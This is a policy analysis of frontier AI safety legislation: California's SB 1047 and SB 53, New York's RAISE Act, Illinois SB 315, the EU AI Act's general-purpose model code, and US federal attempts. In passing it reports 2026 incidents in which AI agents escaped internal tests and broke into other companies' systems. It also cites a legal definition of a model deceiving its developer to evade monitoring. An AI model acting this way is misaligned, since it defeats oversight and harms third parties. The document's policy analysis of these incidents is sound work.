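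Lawmakers can also make a law's minimum requirements easier to raise. California's act requires companies to explain how they incorporate recognised standards and industry best practices, so expectations may rise as those practices improve. But requiring companies to explain their approach is weaker than requiring them to adopt the best one available. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions of who and what the act covers, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make such changes directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

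The federal bill would let an official set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could strengthen the frameworks without another act of Congress. The same official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that bring a developer under the law, which could only reduce the number of companies covered. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no power to lower the thresholds. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

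## Passing state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Legislature passed two bills on frontier models, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Senate Bill 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care, build a shutdown capability and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

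### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required a developer to secure a model against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol resembled the frameworks that companies were already publishing, but many of those would not have met the bill's drafting standard, which required that a third party be able to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed the protocol.

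The developer had to assess whether a model could cause a "critical harm" before releasing it or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

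The duty of reasonable care would have made voluntary practice legally important even for companies that had promised nothing. In deciding whether a developer had been careful enough, a court could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that weakened its protocol the day before a release would still have owed the same duty. SB 53 contains no equivalent duty.

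Several provisions would have helped the state detect breaches. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, penalties, and an order to stop a violation.

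### Who fought the bill

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Opposition grew over the summer, and Wiener amended the bill on August 15 in response to industry advice. He dropped the threat of perjury charges and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. He also lowered the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", though critics still thought it too demanding.

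Anthropic had proposed large changes to the bill. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Nine members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

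Open models were one of the hardest problems because anyone can alter a model's weights once they are published, and the developer can't take them back. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. The final text addressed part of this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that many altered versions of its model, including those made by strangers, would not cause critical harm. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig thought the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular. That may have been true for users, but companies deciding whether to publish their models still faced legal risk.

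Both sides claimed public support. In late August, a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that about 70% of Californians supported the bill. A Chamber of Commerce poll found 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber described small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. The institute mentioned catastrophic harm and safety tests in its question, but no costs. Neither poll is much help in judging what voters would think after hearing both arguments.

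The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed the next day, 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had strongly resisted the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). More than 100 employees of AI companies had asked him to sign it.

### The veto and the expert working group

Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe happened. His main objection was to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not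 anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill dated September 11, 2025, quotes the veto message at greater length, including his call for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

The law he signed a year later does little to address the first objection. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties only to companies with high revenue, so it excludes small developers more completely than SB 1047 did. It differs in demanding less of the companies it covers. This suggests that SB 1047's duties, and the opposition they provoked, mattered more to the veto than its threshold did, though he did not say so in his veto message.

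Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to get the analysis he wanted. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss the group as supporters of the bill. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

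The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders check them, but it did not endorse a particular bill. It supported whistleblower protections and an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It warned against using size alone to decide which companies to cover, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The group thought training compute worked best as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

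Some of the report's arguments came from history. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and the group thought disclosure would have helped. It thought outside assessment would have helped with energy companies, which had documented potentially irreversible harms in internal studies.

The report also cited the companies' own publications, including a Google document saying that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and an OpenAI document saying that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic later complained that ambiguous results like these had failed to persuade governments, but they had some effect in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis for a hearing on July 16, quotes both passages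 to explain why the bill should make developers disclose their danger thresholds.

### How SB 53 passed

SB 53 originally covered other subjects, and in July 2025 its official description still read "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster for researchers that had also been part of SB 1047. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28, almost three weeks before the working group finished, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of senators' support for the final version.

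The Assembly made most of the changes to the safety provisions. It amended the bill in July and twice in early September, then passed it 59 to 7 on September 12. The Senate accepted the changes the next day, 29 to 8. The bill drew fewer no votes than SB 1047, down from 16 to 7 in the Assembly but only from 9 to 8 in the Senate. Narrowing the bill made the most difference with the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 but signed this one.

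*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that had promised safety tests and protocols, and claims that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". SB 53 does codify the promise to write and publish a framework. But the Seoul signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold. SB 53 makes such a promise enforceable only where a large developer has put it in its framework.

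### What the enacted text requires

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An independent start-up that raised $5 billion and trained such a model before selling anything would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

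California requires large developers to write a framework describing their approach to ten subjects and to review it at least once a year. The subjects include danger thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and internal governance. Most of the ten appear in the companies' voluntary frameworks, but California's list omits conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and full capability elicitation, which most of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included. A developer must explain how it reviews its protections when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it does not have to say what would make it halt deployment or development.

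Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and provide a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains the required information is sufficient. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

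**Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition has four parts:

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
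- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

This list is short. The theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not qualify if nobody had yet been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 might not have qualified either, because the reported losses were only data and credentials. The fourth part would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in would have fitted SB 1047 better, because that bill required developers to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

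**Internal use.** Companies often use their best models internally for months before release, and a transparency report comes too late to reveal risks from that period. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents that leaves out the companies' names.

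**Whistleblowers.** If a protected employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues. Employees who use the company's anonymous channel must get monthly updates on what the company has done about their concern.

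**Penalties.** The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and departures from the framework. A company has a defence if it made a misleading statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty clause names only large developers. Smaller developers must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but AGORA's copy of the act contains no civil penalty for failing to do so.

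### What the Legislature cut

The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53: the one that the Assembly committee approved in July 2025 and the one that became law.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, beyond the compute threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | All, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
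| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and implement a protocol | Publish and comply with a framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Disclose whether it exists | Not mentioned |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
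| Assessments of internal use | Part of the general duty | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10,000 to $10 million, by seriousness | $1 million |

The largest loss between July and September was the audit requirement. Under the July version, an auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. The second task was well designed, because a developer that avoids precise commitments is hard to catch breaking them. The auditor would have reported that vagueness as a finding, then sent a summary to the Attorney General.

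In July, committee staff strongly defended the audit clause. They compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades her own exam, and argued that the bill's aims "will necessarily require third-party verification". By September 11 the clause had been removed, and the staff's new analysis listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Some summaries of the act still list audits from 2030, but the enacted text contains no audit requirement. Large developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

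Other deletions attracted less attention. The July version required a protocol to describe the developer's practices "in specific detail", but the enacted text omits that phrase. The July version also required the developer to notify the state the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which would have alerted officials to a dangerous capability before anyone was harmed. Under the enacted definition, most incidents become reportable only after someone has been killed or injured. The enacted text also removed protection for contractors, so an outside tester who finds that a company has misled the public has less protection than the employee who hired her.

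The enacted text lowers the maximum penalty for the most serious repeat violations and raises it for minor ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a reduction in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, but the July text reserved the higher figure for a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For an accidental and harmless breach, such as a late report, the July maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct the mistake without penalty. The enacted text removes the tiers and the grace period, so the $1 million maximum also covers a late report, though the size of an actual penalty must still reflect the severity of the violation.

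The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The final September text was stronger in one important respect, because it also required the developer to "comply with" the protocol and listed failure to comply among the violations that carry a penalty.

### Supporters, opponents and critics

On September 8, 2025, three days after the last amendments, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 for three main reasons. The bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. They relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had relied on what Anthropic called prescriptive technical mandates. Anthropic (2025) also warned that without a law, companies might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

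The endorsement fits the commercial motive for codification, but the warning also proved reasonable. Less than six months later, competition led Anthropic itself to withdraw its general pledge to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented that withdrawal.

Anthropic also named three weaknesses, none of which concerned audits. It said that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and protections, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

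The committee's September list of supporters and opponents includes neither OpenAI nor Meta, though both had resisted SB 1047. Their absence is some evidence that the narrower bill worried them less, but they could have lobbied against it privately or left public opposition to trade groups.

Trade groups still objected to the bill after the audit requirement was removed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and others opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, these three asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty and for clearer limits on a developer's responsibility when someone else modifies its model. They thought quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments were unnecessary and could expose sensitive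 information to hackers. They also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error.

The groups' most interesting complaint was that the bill covered too few companies. Quoting the working group, they argued that a revenue threshold would miss a developer such as DeepSeek while catching an established company that was only experimenting with AI. The point about DeepSeek is a sound criticism of the law. It also served the groups' large members, who did not want duties that smaller competitors escaped. But lowering the threshold would have revived the complaint about burdens on start-ups, which had damaged SB 1047. Legislators tried to manage this trade-off by requiring a short report from smaller frontier developers and a yearly review of the definitions.

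Critics who wanted a stronger law could cite the committee's September analysis. It calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and its enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's. It also says that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, and that removing the audit went against the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

One supporter, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, responded that the state had fewer legal requirements for AI companies than for sandwich shops. Compared with having no law, publication gives journalists, investors and rival companies something to criticise, and the Attorney General something to enforce. Wiener's office added that the EU's AI Act makes companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California requires a less detailed version that anyone can read. Officials who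 see the full plan are better placed to find technical faults, but publication makes it harder for a company to weaken its plan unnoticed.

### New York moves towards California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California's passed SB 53. Like SB 53, it required a written safety protocol and incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills in July 2025 and found New York's tougher in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. California's bill had some features New York's lacked, including a transparency report for each released model and an internal channel for employees' concerns.

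The committee also called New York's independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" and used them to support adding audits to SB 53. But its footnote links to an earlier version of the RAISE Act, so the comparison may not match the one that passed. The September analysis repeats most of the comparison but leaves out the audits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a ban, similar to one in SB 1047, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) report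 that developers must register from November 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York kept a faster warning system than California's and added a registration requirement, but gave up the power to forbid a dangerous release. In both states, the duty to publish a safety protocol became law, but the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not, even though the legislature had passed it. Because California had acted first, New York could copy requirements that the largest developers would have to meet anyway, which made them easy for those developers to accept. This also makes it difficult for a second state to go much further, since any stricter duty stands out as a new burden.

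### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 went further on one point by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, two years before the start date California had dropped. California's proposed start date had already changed repeatedly. In 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that audits under SB 1047 begin in 2028, but the bill that reached Newsom required them from 2026.

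| Text | Start of yearly independent audits |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, committee proposal | 2028 |
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 2030 |
| SB 53, as enacted | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 |

California returned to the subject of audits in September 2026 with two measures on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee that had added the audit clause later dropped from SB 53. In July 2025, that committee named AB 1405 among several auditing bills that had met the same objection, that there were too few qualified auditors.

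That objection helps explain why audits returned so soon. During the working group's public consultation, people had pointed out that the field was immature and had no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. These problems are reasons to delay an audit requirement or to build up the profession first, but not to let developers check themselves indefinitely. Committee staff had already drawn that conclusion in July 2025, when they argued that government should help create a market for auditors if commercial demand would not. A fixed date helps create that market, because a firm can hire and train staff for 2028 if it knows that clients will then be legally required to pay for audits.

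SB 53 also made audits more useful. An auditor needs written commitments to check a company against, and from January 2026 California required every large developer to have them. Without audits, the state has to detect breaches from the developer's own publications, confidential summaries and whatever employees choose to report, which are poor ways to discover that a company secretly skipped a test.

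The events of 2026 probably helped too. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge reminded legislators that company policies could change quickly, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer's controls could fail without the developer noticing right away. The FRONTIER Act included yearly audits, and in late September six developers accepted outside checks in their accord with the White House. After that, companies could still argue about who should audit them and what the audits should cover, but they could less easily claim that outside audits were impossible.

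## Writing detailed rules with the companies in the European Union

The California Legislature made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had been publishing them for two years. The European Union started with a law, the AI Act of 2024, which gives the developers of the most capable models a few broad duties. The EU then brought companies, academics and campaigners together to write a code of practice on how to meet those duties. The drafters borrowed from the companies' own frameworks.

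### What the act requires of general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but national governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

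Article 53 covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if it is just as capable, so it has a way to reach the efficient models that California's law may miss. The developer of such a model must:

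- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days a company has to report an incident. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail. It requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to help developers and others write the codes by May 2, 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. This gave companies a reason to take part that they lacked in Washington and Seoul, where the alternative to a pledge was usually no rule.

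### The rules that the 2026 Omnibus postponed

Reports that the EU has delayed its AI law mostly concern a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules apply based on how people use a system, such as to sort job applicants or run a medical device, however powerful the underlying model is. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most of these duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. One postponed duty requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November 2026.

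The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 53 and 55 or the Commission's power to enforce them. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, but this doesn't help the leading companies much, because they have all released newer models since.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral's, had asked for more: a two-year pause covering both sets of rules. The Commission justified the high-risk delay largely by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It could not easily have made that argument about general-purpose models, because the code was finished and most of the large developers had signed it. Having company practice to draw on probably helped keep the general-purpose rules on schedule.

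### How the drafters wrote the code

Drafting began on September 30, 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. The chairs were Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert for transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald for risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio for technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake for governance. Nearly 1,000 participants commented, including developers, academics, campaign groups and national authorities.

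The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first was an outline with many open questions. The third had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, which the experts cut to ten in the final version, partly by merging them. They finished on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

They also shortened the list of systemic risks that every developer of such a model had to address. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination became one of several risks for a company to consider. Civil society groups objected, and the final code also requires signatories to go through a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks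 to fundamental rights, but gives them more say over which of these they take further.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large developers had been given privileged access. The experts held separate workshops with companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they often had to show support for a question with an emoji vote. The Commission had announced the separate workshops at the outset, describing the developers as the code's main addressees because they would have to follow it. It also promised to give all participants the minutes. Campaigners would therefore be able to read what the companies had asked for, but not respond during the workshops.

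It is harder to say how the companies' access affected the code. The shorter list of compulsory risks suited the companies, whose own frameworks mostly covered weapons and cyberattacks and rarely covered discrimination. The drafters may also have thought that discrimination was harder to measure as a property of a model. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, since the final code contains requirements that few of them had volunteered to meet.

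### From company frameworks to the code

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help developers meet Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is for models with systemic risk. Its central document is a written safety framework, a type of document the companies already knew.

**Risk tiers.** A signatory must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Anthropic's thresholds have much the same structure. The code goes further by making companies plan for future models. As Zhang and colleagues explain, at least one tier must describe capabilities that current models have not reached, and the company must estimate when it might build a model that surpasses the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare.

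A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so this commitment still applied to it after February 2026, when it withdrew its general pledge to pause. However, each company sets its own level of acceptable risk and could raise that level instead of holding back the model. It would have to give the regulator, the AI Office, the full text of its revised framework within five working days, whereas California gives developers 30 days to publish a change. The AI Office could then object that the new level breaches Article 55.

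**External evaluation.** Anthropic, OpenAI and others had let outside groups test some of their models, on terms the companies set. The code makes independent testing the default, with two exceptions. A company may skip it if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, judged by benchmark results and features such as architecture, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Usually only the developer knows enough about two models to show that they are alike, so the first exception will mostly help companies that are updating their own products. The second could excuse many companies while there are few qualified evaluators.

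Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that using external experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office takes the same view, a company that refused the code may still have to meet this part of it.

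**Incident reporting.** This measure comes more from the statute than from the companies. METR looked for nine elements in company frameworks, and none of them was a duty to tell a government about an incident. The code turns the statute's phrase "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for a first report |
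|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A theft of weights that has hurt nobody is therefore reportable in the EU but not in California. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do it.

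The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already written rules about for themselves. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The drafters left some doubt about what these requirements mean in practice. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist. It helps companies interpret commitments that the code developed from a single sentence in the statute on mitigating risk.

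The code requires less public disclosure than California's law. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not at all for a model that is no riskier than comparable ones already on the market. Journalists and rival researchers may therefore see nothing, although officials see a great deal.

### Who signed and who refused

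Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. By December 2025, Mistral and IBM had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. They may still have complied with the code, which doesn't require a framework from a company whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. A company above the threshold may be able to show its framework only to the AI Office.

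xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It must still comply with Article 53 by other means.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta had a point about scope, since the act doesn't expressly require outside evaluators or set a five-day deadline. But a code that only repeated Article 55 would not have helped anyone comply with it, and Meta was free to propose other ways of meeting the same duties. Its complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code knows less about what the regulator will accept. The large Chinese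 developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either.

The AI Office checks whether signatories follow the code, whereas a company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to persuade officials that its own methods are as good. The Commission also said it would work with signatories that had not fully implemented the code in the first year, and it can take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not give a company immunity, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to face detailed questions over specific incidents, had both signed.

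### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers who breached their duties. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the new powers: the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a powerful model and no sales could face that fine in Europe, but California's penalty clause wouldn't apply to it.

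Eight days later, a procedural regulation took effect. It covers how developers must give officials technical access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond before any fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every such developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright,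 as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. If the answers are inadequate, officials can test the model themselves.

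The summer's break-ins soon gave the AI Office a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

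Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic's experience supports this. It found three break-ins only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the OpenAI incident, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The five-day deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it does little good if the company isn't looking for incidents.

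Some lawyers also argue that the act does not cover the break-ins because they began in internal tests. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

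The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack does the victim just as much harm when the model is unreleased. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and may still apply when a test goes wrong. The Commission's better argument may be that an agent that gets into other companies' live systems is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules, like California's, may not cover break-ins of this kind.

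In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources suggested that treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research could be another way around the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any finding of a breach or fine under these rules.

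To prove a breach, the AI Office would need to test the companies' claims as well as read them. The office had 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe in June 2026. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models.

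Some outsiders doubt that this is enough. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market as well as requests for information. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so fining OpenAI or Anthropic would also strain relations with the United States, which a Californian penalty would not.

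## Attempts to pass a federal law in the United States

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. American officials therefore lack a statute like the European one on general-purpose AI, which now lets officials fine developers who breach it. Presidents have issued executive orders instead, and much of the effort in Washington has gone into stopping states from passing their own laws.

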